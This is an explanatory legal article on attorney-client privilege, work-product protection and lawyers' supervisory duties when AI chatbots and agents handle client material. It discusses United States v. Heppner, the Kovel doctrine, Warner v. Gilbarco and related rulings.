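# Privilege, confidentiality and the supervision of AI agents in legal practice

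## What lawyers hand to AI agents, and the duties that come with it

An AI agent (vendors also use the term "agentic AI") is software built around a large language model that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and using tools such as email, file stores or databases without a prompt for each step. Lawyers now give these agents work that might otherwise go to a junior lawyer or paralegal, such as reviewing contracts, building chronologies, sorting documents to hand over to the other side in a lawsuit, and drafting briefs. Rules of evidence and procedure determine whether an opponent can obtain what a client and a lawyer have written, including what they typed into a machine. Rules of professional conduct govern what a lawyer may reveal, how carefully a lawyer must check the work, and who is responsible when a helper makes a mistake. The people who drafted those rules mostly had human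 helpers in mind, and courts and bar associations are still working out how far the rules apply to AI agents.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A basic chatbot handles one exchange at a time. The lawyer types a question, perhaps pastes in a paragraph from a contract, reads the reply and decides what to do with it. The company that runs the chatbot receives the question and any pasted text, but nothing else from the file.

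An agent runs in a loop. The lawyer states a goal, and the software around the model gives it a list of tools with a description of each. The model then outputs a request to use one of them, such as searching a folder for "seal failure" or opening a PDF. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. This continues until the model produces a finished answer or reaches a point where a human must approve the next step. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines agentic systems as those that can plan, select tools and "execute tasks without immediate human intervention".

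Vendors sell the two kinds of product side by side. Anthropic's *Deploying Claude across the legal industry* recommends a chat product for research and a separate one, Cowork, for work on a whole matter across files and applications. Cowork can reach many outside systems. Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* (2026) lists more than 20 new connectors, which are software links built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for letting a model call outside programs. They connect to the document stores where many firms keep their client files (iManage, NetDocuments) and to platforms for reviewing evidence. In Outlook, Anthropic's model sorts incoming work, drafts replies and schedules follow-ups. Firms can also schedule tasks, so that a weekly sweep of new regulations or a sorting of new matters starts automatically. For legal research, *CourtListener Is Now Available Inside Claude*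 (O'Diah, 2026) describes agents searching case law and court dockets in CourtListener, the nonprofit Free Law Project's database, and checking citations against it.

Once a firm connects its document store to an AI agent, the connection stays in place for later tasks, and the lawyer no longer chooses which paragraph to paste. Anthropic says the iManage and NetDocuments connectors respect the firm's existing permissions. This limits what the agent can reach, but a senior partner's permissions may cover a great many clients.

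By the autumn of 2026, all the largest American vendors had a product of this kind. Microsoft launched its own on October 15, the fourth in five months after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*. Lawyers can use it to track deadlines across a portfolio of contracts or build a case chronology from emails, meetings and files. Microsoft reported that about 1,800 users kept roughly 70% of the edits its contract-editing agent suggested during six months of early testing. The rejected edits show that testers read the suggestions before accepting them, at least in a tool that shows each one as a tracked change. They don't give an error rate, because a lawyer may reject an edit out of taste.

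Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) draws on responses from more than 700 lawyers, and its 83% covers any AI used at work, including chatbots and agents. The share depends on who is surveyed: the State Bar of Texas' *Texas Attorneys' AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026) reports 62% for Texas attorneys, up from 30% two years earlier. Agents probably still account for the smaller part of this use. In *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?*, Ambrogi (2026) reports that the most common uses in an International Legal Technology Association survey of more than 500 firms were first drafts, meeting notes, research and summaries, all of which a chatbot can do.

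### An agent at work on a lawsuit

Suppose a buyer has sued Brandt Pumps, a manufacturer, in federal court, claiming that faulty irrigation pumps ruined a harvest. The partner defending Brandt has connected an agent to the client folder in her firm's document store, her mailbox, a research database and a court-filing account. In a single instruction, she tells the agent to answer the buyer's discovery request (a pretrial demand for documents relevant to the case) and to draft a motion asking the judge to throw out the claim for lost profits.

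To answer the discovery request, the agent opens the files in the folder, searches the mailbox for correspondence with Brandt, and picks out what the buyer has requested. It also drafts a privilege log, a list describing the documents a party is withholding. For the motion, it searches the research database, selects cases and writes an argument around them. The partner hasn't chosen any of the files the agent opens and may not have looked at most of them for months. The model usually runs on a vendor's servers, so the agent sends the text of each file it opens to those servers.

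The agent could then send the discovery answers using only the mailbox, since parties send these to each other and do not ordinarily file them with the court. The motion has to go through the filing account. InfoTrack, a company that connects agents to court e-filing systems, describes the process in its technical documentation. The agent passes the documents to a filing tool, the tool extracts the case details and calculates the fee, and the user reviews a summary and confirms.

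In InfoTrack's demonstration, a Texas divorce case, the summary lists the court, the parties and a description of each document. A user could not learn from it whether the cases cited in a motion exist. InfoTrack warns software developers, "An agent still files as a person." Even where a product files autonomously, the record identifies the user whose account the agent used, who in the Brandt case is the partner.

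### One memo under three protections

The Brandt folder contains a memo that the partner wrote to the company's chief executive six weeks after the buyer sued. In it, she reports what the plant manager told her about a bad batch of seals, puts the odds of losing at 60% and recommends a settlement figure. Privilege, work-product protection and the duty of confidentiality all cover the memo. Lawyers who call a document "confidential" can mean any of these three protections, which work quite differently once outsiders obtain the document.

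Attorney-client privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court proceedings if they were made to get legal advice. It is largely judge-made law. Under *Article V. Privileges (Rules 501-502)* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, federal courts apply this common law, except that state privilege law governs where state law supplies the claim or defense, as it would in an ordinary dispute over defective pumps. The privilege protects the communication but not the underlying facts, so the buyer's lawyers cannot have the memo, but they can question the plant manager under oath about the seals. The privilege belongs to the client, so Brandt can give it up, and the chief executive might do so accidentally by forwarding the memo to a friend in the trade.

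Work-product protection is a separate rule that shields material prepared for litigation from the other side, most strongly where it shows a lawyer's thinking. The Supreme Court established it in *Hickman v. Taylor* in 1947, and Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3) now contains most of it. The material doesn't have to be communicated, so the memo would qualify if the partner had written it for the lawsuit, even if no one else ever received it. Federal Rule of Evidence 502 defines the protection as covering "tangible material (or its intangible equivalent)", which seems broad enough to include a draft that exists only in an agent's working session.

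Work-product protection, unlike privilege, can be overcome by a showing of need. If the plant manager died, the buyer could seek the memo's account of what he had said by showing a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. The judge would still have to protect the odds and the settlement figure from disclosure, because they are the lawyer's opinions. Privilege would block the request for this particular memo anyway, but the exception matters for notes that the partner kept to herself. Work-product protection is also harder to lose than privilege. Lawyer and client can each assert it, and most courts treat it as lost only when a disclosure gives the material to an opponent or makes that substantially more likely. So the chief executive's email to a friend could forfeit the privilege in the memo but leave its work-product protection in place.

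The duty of confidentiality is a lawyer's professional duty not to reveal information about a client's matter. It comes from Rule 1.6 of the Model Rules, the American Bar Association's model code of lawyer conduct, which states adopt in their own versions. It applies everywhere, including in social settings, and covers far more than the memo. *Ethical Obligation to Preserve Attorney-Client Privilege* (2023) takes it to include the client's name and the fact that the lawyer acts for the client. The duty binds only the lawyer, so Brandt's chief executive may talk to anyone. Brandt can release the partner from the duty by giving informed consent, but a leak by someone else does not release her.

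The duty of confidentiality is broad, but it doesn't justify withholding documents in discovery. The folder also holds maintenance invoices for the pumps. The partner may not show them to a neighbor, but she must hand them over if they are relevant and the buyer requests them, because an ordinary business record is neither a request for legal advice nor something written for the lawsuit. An agent would make a serious mistake in discovery if it withheld everything confidential or if it produced everything relevant.

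Waiver is the loss of privilege or work-product protection, usually by disclosing the protected material to someone outside the protected relationship. Suppose the agent fails to recognize the memo as protected and emails it to the buyer's lawyers along with 900 other files. Under Rule 502, an accidental disclosure in a federal case waives nothing if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. The argument would then be about the partner's precautions, such as whether she checked a sample of the files before they went out or had set the agent to hold back anything with her name on it. If she had disclosed the memo on purpose, to support an argument about the seals, the waiver could extend to other documents on the same subject that ought in fairness to be considered with it. Judges can remove much of this risk by ordering in advance that disclosures connected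 with the case waive nothing.

A harder question arises earlier, when the agent opens the memo and the text passes to the company that runs the model, because that company may count as an outsider. Law firms have long kept client files with outside storage and email providers without giving up privilege, which favors protection, but terms of service differ, and some vendors reserve the right to reuse what customers type. Clients can raise the same problem by using AI themselves. *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* (Robert, 2026) reports that Patrick McEuen, director of operations at an Ohio law firm, has seen clients share financial records with ChatGPT and Claude, and that the firm now covers AI use in its engagement letters. Such records are seldom privileged, but a client can just as easily paste in a lawyer's memo, which is privileged.

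### The duties on the lawyer

Six duties recur in the rulings and opinions on AI in legal work. Five come from the Model Rules and one from the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure.

- Competence (Model Rule 1.1): a lawyer must bring to a matter the legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that it reasonably requires.
- Confidentiality (Model Rule 1.6): a lawyer must not reveal information about the representation without the client's informed consent, implied authority or a listed exception, and must make reasonable efforts to keep it from leaking.
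- Candor to the court (Model Rule 3.3): a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, and must correct any false statement of material fact or law that the lawyer has already made to it.
- Management of a firm (Model Rule 5.1): partners and other managers must make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that give reasonable assurance that the firm's lawyers follow the conduct rules.
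- Supervision of nonlawyers (Model Rule 5.3): lawyers who manage or supervise nonlawyer helpers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the helpers' conduct fits the lawyers' own professional obligations.
- Signature (Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11): a lawyer, or a party without one, must sign every motion, and whoever presents it to the court certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in law or a serious case for changing the law, and its factual claims have or are likely to find evidence behind them.

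The duty of candor resembles the duties that come with signing a filing, but they cover different failures. If the agent's motion for Brandt cites a case that does not exist, and the partner files it believing the case is real, she has not knowingly misled anyone and so has not yet breached Rule 3.3. Once she learns the truth, that rule obliges her to correct the record. She may well have breached Rule 11 already, because it turns on whether she made a reasonable inquiry. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York federal judge fined lawyers under Rule 11 in 2023 over cases ChatGPT had invented. Rule 11 does not apply to the agent's discovery answer, but Rule 26(g) requires the partner to sign that too, and her signature certifies that she made a reasonable inquiry.

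Firms seem to have neglected the management duty most. Heidrick (2026), in *AI Adoption Is Outpacing How Firms Manage It*, reports that only 9% of firms have a written, actively enforced policy on AI, and more than half have given no training in its responsible use. Those numbers come from a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by 8am, Heidrick's employer, which sells software to law firms and paid for the article. The company has some interest in making firms feel behind, but the shortfall would matter even if the survey greatly overstated it.

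### Which authority counts for more

Authorities on these questions vary widely in legal force. Court rulings have the most, because they decide actual disputes and judges can enforce them. An appeals court's decision binds the trial courts beneath it, while a trial judge's ruling binds the parties in that case and other judges may choose whether to follow it.

The American Bar Association's Model Rules become binding only when a state adopts its own version, normally through its highest court. A lawyer who then breaks one of the state's rules risks discipline, up to the loss of the license to practice. A comment to a rule guides its interpretation, but the rule's text prevails if the two conflict. Comments can still carry a lot of weight in practice. For example, North Dakota Courts publish the state's Rule 1.6 with a comment that extends the duty of confidentiality to all information relating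 to the representation, "whatever its source".

An advisory ethics opinion, which is a bar body's published reading of the conduct rules, carries the least authority. A judge or disciplinary panel may find it persuasive but is normally free to disregard it. Bar bodies can respond fastest to new technology through these opinions, because a committee need not wait for a lawsuit or for a court to amend a rule.

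The ranking is complicated by the fact that conduct rules and privilege address different questions. An ethics opinion that allows lawyers to use a certain kind of AI tool, with suitable precautions, concerns discipline. It does not bind a judge deciding whether the tool's vendor was an outsider for purposes of waiver. The partner could follow every opinion her state bar has issued on AI and still lose the privilege in the Brandt memo.

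## United States v. Heppner, where a client's chats with Claude were not privileged

Clients can lose protection for their own preparations even if their lawyers do nothing. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) ruled in February 2026 that prosecutors could read a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's AI, because neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered them. Rakoff, a federal trial judge in the Southern District of New York, knew of no earlier American case on the point. Heppner used a chatbot one prompt at a time rather than an agent, but Rakoff had to decide whether an AI company is an outsider and how far its terms of service defeat confidentiality. Both questions also arise whenever an agent opens a client's file.

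### The documents and how prosecutors got them

Bradley Heppner was an executive of several companies, including the publicly traded GWG Holdings. On October 28, 2025, a grand jury indicted him on charges of defrauding GWG's investors of more than $150 million through undisclosed dealings with companies he controlled. FBI agents arrested him in early November and searched his home under a warrant. They seized papers and devices, including about 31 documents that recorded his conversations with Claude.

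Heppner had created the documents earlier in 2025, after he received a grand jury subpoena and it was clear that he was the target of the investigation. He had lawyers by then, but they hadn't suggested using AI. He prepared reports that outlined a defense strategy and the factual and legal arguments he might make against the charges he expected. Some of what he typed in came from his lawyers, and he later shared the results with them. According to *Federal Court Rejects Privilege Assertion for AI-Generated Research* (Del Pizzo and Singh, 2026), he used the consumer version of Claude, and his lawyers' privilege log described the documents as AI-generated analysis "conveying facts to counsel".

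His lawyers claimed privilege on the grounds that the documents contained information from counsel, that Heppner had made them to talk to counsel, and that he had then shared them with counsel. But they conceded that they "did not direct" him to use Claude, which weakened nearly every argument they had. Prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until the judge decided. Rakoff ruled for the government from the bench on February 10 and gave written reasons on February 17.

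### Why the exchanges were not privileged

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind Rakoff, treats a communication as privileged if it is between a client and their lawyer, is intended to be and is in fact kept confidential, and is made to obtain or provide legal advice. Rakoff found that Heppner's documents lacked "at least two, if not all three" of these elements.

No lawyer took part in the exchanges, and Rakoff held that this alone defeated the privilege claim. Some commentators had argued that Claude's lack of a law license hardly matters because prompting an AI resembles typing into an online word processor. Rakoff answered that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either. He also quoted an essay by the legal scholar Ira Robbins, who argues that every recognized privilege requires "a trusting human relationship". For a client, that relationship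 is with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and is subject to discipline.

On confidentiality, Rakoff relied on Anthropic's privacy policy as of February 2025. Under that policy, Anthropic collected what users typed and what Claude produced, used both for training, and reserved the right to disclose them to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities", even without a subpoena. Rakoff concluded that a user who had accepted those terms could not reasonably expect confidentiality. Privilege can cover private notes that a client writes before a meeting with counsel, but Rakoff considered Heppner's documents different because Heppner had shared the equivalent of his notes with Claude first.

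Rakoff thought the purpose of the exchanges was perhaps "a closer call". Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude expressly in order to talk to them. Because none of them had directed him to use it, Rakoff asked instead whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and he noted that Claude disclaims giving any. Prosecutors had tested this by asking Claude, which replied that it wasn't a lawyer and that the user should consult one. This is probably the weakest part of the opinion. The prosecutors' test doesn't reliably show what Heppner wanted months earlier, and the reports he got were full of legal argument despite any disclaimer. But the point didn't affect the result, because the absence of a lawyer would have defeated his claim even if he had wanted Claude's legal advice.

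### Why sending them to counsel did not help

A communication that is not privileged when it is made cannot become privileged later. Rakoff wrote that unprivileged communications are not "alchemically changed" into privileged ones when a client shares them with a lawyer. Otherwise, a company could hide any awkward record by forwarding it to its attorneys.

The same rule could apply to Brandt Pumps, the manufacturer in the earlier example. If its chief executive asks a public chatbot whether to settle and then emails the transcript to the partner with a request for advice, the request is privileged. Sending the transcript doesn't change its status, so the buyer could demand it unless work-product protection applied.

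The ruling also bears on clients who share their lawyer's advice with a chatbot, such as an executive who pastes in a partner's settlement memo. Heppner's lawyers had argued in passing that his documents were privileged because they incorporated information from counsel. Rakoff replied in a footnote that, even if some of that information was privileged, Heppner had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, just as he would have by sharing it with anyone else. The footnote doesn't settle whether an opponent could then demand the original advice from the lawyer's files.

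In *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, law professors Roth and Wexler treat the two questions separately. They imagine a client who tells his lawyer that he robbed a bank, then writes the same thing in his diary and adds that he has told his lawyer. The diary entry is not privileged, at least where it confesses to the crime, but the conversation with the lawyer still is. That conclusion seems right for a client who retells facts in his own words. It offers less reassurance to Brandt's chief executive, who would be disclosing the lawyer's advice itself, and to a company rather than a diary.

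### Why work-product protection failed

Rakoff was willing to assume that Heppner had prepared the documents in anticipation of litigation. He still refused work-product protection, because the Second Circuit describes the doctrine as covering material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel" and says its purpose is to protect lawyers' thinking. Heppner had acted on his own. His lawyers also accepted that the documents affected the defense strategy later but did not reflect it when he created them.

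The defense relied on two authorities. The first, Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 16(b)(2)(A), exempts documents "made by the defendant" from the defense's pretrial discovery obligations. Rakoff held that the rule did not apply because agents had seized these documents under a warrant that the defense did not challenge. The second was *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 decision in which a magistrate judge of the same court protected a litigant's own communications without proof that a lawyer had directed the work. Rakoff was not bound by that decision and disagreed with it.

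The critics' best textual argument rests on Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3), which protects material prepared "by or for another party or its representative". Roth and Wexler point out that this plainly includes what a party writes without a lawyer. *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026) defends the ruling on the grounds that Rakoff was handling a criminal case and would have had to depart from a 23-year-old Second Circuit rule. Both sides may be right. A trial judge in Manhattan had little room to rule otherwise, but Brandt's chief executive, in a civil case under Rule 26, could have a good claim to protect the same kind of document.

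Heppner could not count on work-product protection in every court. Roth and Wexler acknowledge that the Fifth Circuit held in 1981 that the doctrine does not cover materials a client prepares. In 2017 a federal judge in Alabama took the same view of notes that a defendant had emailed to himself about topics to raise with his attorneys. Roth and Wexler also concede that prosecutors might have obtained Heppner's documents even if the doctrine applied, by showing a substantial need for them.

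### The Kovel doctrine

Lawyers rely on helpers such as secretaries and interpreters, and privilege would be worth little if their presence ended it. The leading case on such helpers is the Second Circuit's 1961 decision in *United States v. Kovel*. Louis Kovel, an accountant employed by a tax law firm, refused to answer a grand jury's questions about a client. A trial judge held him in contempt, reasoning that privilege did not extend to non-lawyers. The Second Circuit vacated the judgment.

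Judge Henry Friendly compared the accountant to an interpreter. A client who speaks only a foreign language needs someone to translate his story for the lawyer, and a client with tangled accounts may need the same kind of help. Under Friendly's test, the helper must be "necessary, or at least highly useful" for effective consultation between client and lawyer, and the purpose of the consultation must be to get the lawyer's advice. A client who only wants an accountant's opinion gets no privilege by hiring the accountant through a law firm.

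Later courts have often applied the test strictly. Roth and Wexler cite a First Circuit decision requiring the helper to be "nearly indispensable" or to serve some specialized purpose, and a Second Circuit decision holding that a conversation isn't privileged just because it significantly assisted the lawyer. A chatbot that merely saves time could fail that test. Roth and Wexler respond that a lawyer with unlimited time could have learned accounting or Farsi, so even the classic cases are partly about lawyers who are short of time.

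Rakoff brought up *Kovel* himself, writing that if counsel had directed Heppner to use Claude, Claude "might arguably be said to have functioned" like a highly trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent. This heavily hedged remark did not affect the outcome, so no court has to follow it. It has still become the main source of practical advice drawn from the case, because it suggests how Heppner could have had a stronger claim to privilege.

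### Changing the facts

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists questions the decision left open, including ones about use at counsel's direction, non-public tools, other providers' privacy policies and a lawyer's own use of AI. Brandt's lawsuit can help work through them.

*Counsel directs the use.* The partner asks Brandt's chief executive to use an AI model to build a chronology of the seal failures for her. Work-product protection now looks strong because he prepares the chronology at counsel's direction. For privilege, the partner could rely on *Kovel*, but she would have to show that her direction was real. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* advises that it must be "genuine, documented, and meaningful", and that labeling a client's research afterwards is not enough. But her direction would not change the provider's terms, so if the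 executive uses a consumer account like Heppner's, a judge who follows Rakoff on confidentiality could still reject the privilege claim.

*The client has a business account with no-training terms.* Del Pizzo and Singh advise lawyers to rely on enterprise tools whose providers contractually commit to confidentiality, do not train on inputs and limit how long they keep them. Such terms remove most of what Rakoff objected to in Anthropic's policy, but they don't change the fact that no lawyer was involved in the chats. Had Heppner used such an account on his own initiative, Rakoff would presumably still have ruled against him.

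*The lawyer is the user.* The partner types her own questions about Brandt's case into a research tool. Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026) describes two California federal cases, *Tremblay* and *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, as treating lawyers' prompts and the resulting outputs as work product. Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege and Discovery* (2026) contrasts *Concord*, where lawyers had written the prompts for an investigation, with *Heppner*. A lawyer's prompts show what she thought worth asking, which is close to the core of what the work-product doctrine protects. Attorney-client privilege may also apply, because courts have held that it can cover research a lawyer does to answer a client's request. Roth and Wexler note that if the lawyer carelessly exposes client information without authority, the client generally keeps the privilege, because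 only the client can waive it.

*An agent acts with no human reading along.* The partner gives her agent one instruction, and it opens the memo, summarizes it and runs searches based on the summary, all without anyone reading the intermediate texts. *Heppner* does not cover this case, and there are arguments both for and against privilege. According to the Bloomberg Law article, the attorney must direct "every step", which would rule out most of what makes an agent useful. *Kovel* was less demanding. In one of Friendly's examples, a lawyer sends a client to an interpreter and instructs the interpreter to interview him and report back, so a human helper can work out of the lawyer's sight and remain within the privilege. By that standard, one clear instruction from the partner may be enough. She also has a good work-product claim because she is preparing for litigation.

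The risk to privilege is greater if the agent belongs to the client. An assistant built into the chief executive's mailbox might summarize the partner's emails before the executive has opened them. In his footnote on waiver, Rakoff assumes that the client chose to share the information, and it is unclear whether switching on a mailbox feature months earlier counts as that choice. *Airbnb v. Tillman* suggests that it might, because the court treated giving an AI agent a folder as submitting the folder's contents.

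### What critics and defenders dispute

Rakoff's critics disagree about where his reasoning went wrong, and some reject each other's arguments. One group disputes the premise that Heppner communicated with a third party. Guo (2026) takes this position in *United States v. Heppner*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. As Roth and Wexler describe her argument, AI is a tool, much like a notepad, and a client who uses it confidentially to prepare to talk to a lawyer should be protected without having to prove that he needed it.

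Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who founded a company that makes AI for courts, make a similar argument in *The Machine Isn't the Interlocutor*. They say that telling a third party destroys privilege because that person might testify, be forced to produce the information or decide to pass it on, and that Claude cannot do any of this. Heppner's own law firm, Quinn Emanuel, also argues for treating AI as a tool in *A Tool-Based Framework* (2026).

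The tool argument works better for Claude than for Anthropic. Claude can't testify, but Anthropic receives the prompts, and a court can order it to produce what it has stored. McCormack and Klapper's best reply is that courts can also order Microsoft and Google to produce stored documents, yet customers don't lose privilege by storing documents with those companies.

Langan and colleagues accept that the terms of service are similar but think training makes a difference. They cite experiments in which researchers extracted text that language models had memorized, including substantial portions of copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other commercial models. If a provider trains on a client's prompts, a later model might reproduce a distinctive passage for a stranger. They claim only that this risk is not zero. Researchers have had most success extracting distinctive or repeated text,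 and a single client's chat is unlikely to appear in training data as often as a popular book. Roth and Wexler also note that privilege law requires reasonable precautions rather than perfect secrecy.

Langan and colleagues also argue that a system that composes new replies, and may remember earlier conversations, does some of what a human conversation partner does. Roth and Wexler partly agree, though they think Rakoff got the law wrong. A client uses a chatbot to acquire expertise as well as to record his own thoughts, and they don't think every idle question should get near-absolute secrecy just because he asked it in private.

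Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) make a different criticism in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, published by Lawfare. They agree that Heppner should have lost, since Claude is not a lawyer and no lawyer told him to use it. They compare him to someone who searches Google for fraud defenses and hands the printout to counsel. But they dispute the premise that a provider's privacy policy can determine whether a conversation is confidential. Rakoff did not need that premise to reach his result. They fear it could remove protection from almost anything a client writes or stores online, because Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 have similar terms.

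They support this with two decisions. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that an employee who read personal email on a work computer kept her privilege despite her employer's monitoring policy. The Second Circuit held in 2024 that Google's terms of service did not extinguish a defendant's expectation of privacy in his emails as against the government. The Second Circuit case was about privacy rather than privilege, so it did not bind Rakoff, but it is in tension with his heavy reliance on terms that few people read. Curl and Kshirsagar would ask whether the client prepared the material for counsel, whether it reveals privileged communications, and whether he took reasonable steps to keep it confidential.

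They also worry about cost, because a client who hires a human interpreter at $50 to $150 an hour, or a forensic accountant at $300 to $500, can keep the privilege, while one who gets similar help from a chatbot for almost nothing may lose it.

Roth and Wexler dispute another premise, that a lawyer must either take part in the exchange or direct it. Friendly wrote in *Kovel* that he saw "no significant difference" between an interpreter the lawyer chooses and one the client brings along. A judge in Washington, D.C., later upheld privilege for notes a client had written in Farsi for his lawyer, although the client's son-in-law was present to interpret when the two discussed them. On this view, Rakoff should have let Heppner try to show that he needed Claude to get effective help from his lawyers. Roth and Wexler admit that he might well have failed, and an executive represented by a major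 law firm seems a poor candidate. An indigent defendant whose public defender has no time to read the file would have a better case.

*Kovel* is hard to extend this way because its helpers mostly carried information between client and lawyer. Heppner used Claude to produce a defense strategy, which is closer to a second opinion, and Roth and Wexler themselves say clients could not expect protection for every second opinion they seek from a chatbot.

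### Later rulings

*Heppner* is a trial judge's decision and binds no other court. Roth and Wexler, whose essay covers rulings as late as June 2026, cite it without mentioning an appeal. Later judges have mostly dealt with work product, and their decisions cannot be sorted simply into agreement or disagreement with Rakoff.

The later case with the most similar facts is from Massachusetts. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2026) reports that a plaintiff in a loan dispute emailed documents to his girlfriend, who ran them through ChatGPT and sent him a draft reply to the other side. His lawyer was not involved. Judge Debra Squires-Lee rejected his claim to work-product protection. In two federal cases, *Morgan v. V2X* and *Warner v. Gilbarco*, AI-assisted work by people without lawyers stayed protected, but she distinguished *Morgan* because this plaintiff had a lawyer. Her reasoning oddly leaves a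 person who hires a lawyer with less protection for his own preparations.

A Texas judge reached the opposite result in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. The defendants demanded an executive's conversations with ChatGPT, arguing that a nonlawyer's chats could not be work product, or that sharing information with ChatGPT had waived any protection. According to Haynes Boone's *Texas Business Court*, Judge Grant Dorfman read the conversations privately and held on June 3, 2026, that the Texas rules protected those prepared in anticipation of litigation. He also imposed transparency obligations on the party claiming protection. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery* groups the case with *Assini*, a New York decision that also protected AI-assisted litigation work. It adds an exception for expert witnesses, citing a Connecticut magistrate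 judge's order that a party produce the prompts its testifying expert had used to select documents. That order was on hold pending an objection.

Prosecutors have also sought chats directly from an AI company. In *United States v. Kim*, a case in the same federal court as *Heppner*, the government sought a defendant's ChatGPT prompts from OpenAI. Inner City Press (2026) reports that the defense objected on June 15 that the results would reveal privileged communications, and that Judge Lorna Schofield told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled. Roth and Wexler record that she denied the challenge a week later. Courts routinely refuse to block a warrant in advance on grounds of privilege, so her ruling should not be read as an endorsement of *Heppner*. A defendant can still ask a judge to keep privileged material from prosecutors after the seizure.

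### The English tribunal's remarks

English judges had commented on the problem three months before Rakoff did. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), dated November 17, 2025 and reported the next year, three immigration judges in the Upper Tribunal considered the conduct of lawyers who had cited nonexistent cases. ("UK" is an anonymous appellant, not the country.) One adviser, Tahir Mohammed, told them he had put draft emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve them, and had uploaded decision letters from the Home Office, which handles immigration, to have them summarized.

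The judges responded that putting such papers into an "open source" tool such as ChatGPT places them "on the internet in the public domain", which breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. They recommended closed tools, such as Microsoft Copilot. A lawyer who uploads confidential papers to an open tool may be referred to a professional regulator, and the judges said the matter should in any event go to the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law.

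Osborne Clarke, a law firm, describes this as the first direct comment by an English court or tribunal on privilege and AI tools, and notes that nobody had asked the judges to decide the point. The judges were much less careful about it than Rakoff. ChatGPT is not open source, which would mean that anyone could inspect and reuse its code, and OpenAI does not publish users' conversations on the internet. The Law Gazette thinks the judges meant the freely accessible version of ChatGPT, as opposed to private installations of Copilot. That distinction is sensible, but it depends on what each provider is allowed to do with the text, and the judges did not discuss any provider's terms.

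Their use of "waive" is also loose. The decision letters came from the opposing side and were probably never privileged, although Mohammed's emails explaining them may have been. Privilege in England belongs to the client, as it does in the United States, so an adviser probably could not give it up by pasting an email into a chatbot without the client's knowledge. In Heppner's case, the client himself had shared the material.

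Heppner might have had a stronger argument for privilege in England, where litigation privilege can protect a client's confidential communications with third parties even if no lawyer directed them. Their dominant purpose must be to get information or advice for a case that is under way or reasonably in prospect. He would still have had to persuade a judge that what he typed into Claude was confidential, and he would have failed if the judge had taken the tribunal's view of public chatbots.

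## Warner v. Gilbarco and Morgan v. V2X, where AI-assisted litigation work stayed protected

Heppner lost both privilege and work-product protection for his chats with Claude. Civil litigants have mostly done better by claiming work product rather than privilege. Much of the difference comes from what each protection is for.

### Why work-product protection survives disclosure

Attorney-client privilege exists so that clients will speak frankly to their lawyers. A client who repeats the conversation to an outsider evidently didn't need secrecy, so courts generally treat the disclosure as ending the privilege. Work-product protection exists to stop one side in a lawsuit from taking the other side's preparation. A lawyer who shows her notes to a consultant or a friendly witness doesn't defeat that purpose, because she has given nothing to her opponent.

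The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., drew this distinction in *United States v. AT&T* in 1980, holding that voluntary disclosure to a third person "should not suffice in itself" to waive work-product protection. Waiver requires disclosure to an adversary, or in a way likely to put the material in an adversary's hands. In the Sixth Circuit's 2002 *Columbia/HCA* decision, a hospital company had waived protection by giving its internal audits to the federal investigators pursuing it.

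An AI company that receives a litigant's prompts may well be a third party, but it is rarely the litigant's opponent. Its terms of service can therefore defeat a privilege claim without defeating a work-product claim.

### Warner v. Gilbarco

The first ruling to apply this to a chatbot user came on February 10, 2026, the day Rakoff ruled against Heppner from the bench. The case was *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc* (2026), an employment dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco and a related company, and she was representing herself (pro se) because her lawyers had withdrawn. The defendants questioned her at length about AI in her deposition, then asked the court to make her hand over "all documents and information concerning her use of third-party AI tools" in the case. They argued that she had waived any protection by using ChatGPT.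 According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, Warner replied that she used it as a "drafting tool" and that the defendants "cannot discover what I think".

Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti denied the request. The defendants had filed it 18 days after the discovery deadline, which was reason enough to deny it, but he gave other reasons too. He found that information about Warner's use of AI was irrelevant, or at best not worth the burden of producing. Rule 26(b)(3) protects what a party prepares for litigation, and a pro se litigant may invoke it. Warner had not waived that protection, because waiver requires disclosure to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. Patti added that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons", even if they have administrators in the background.

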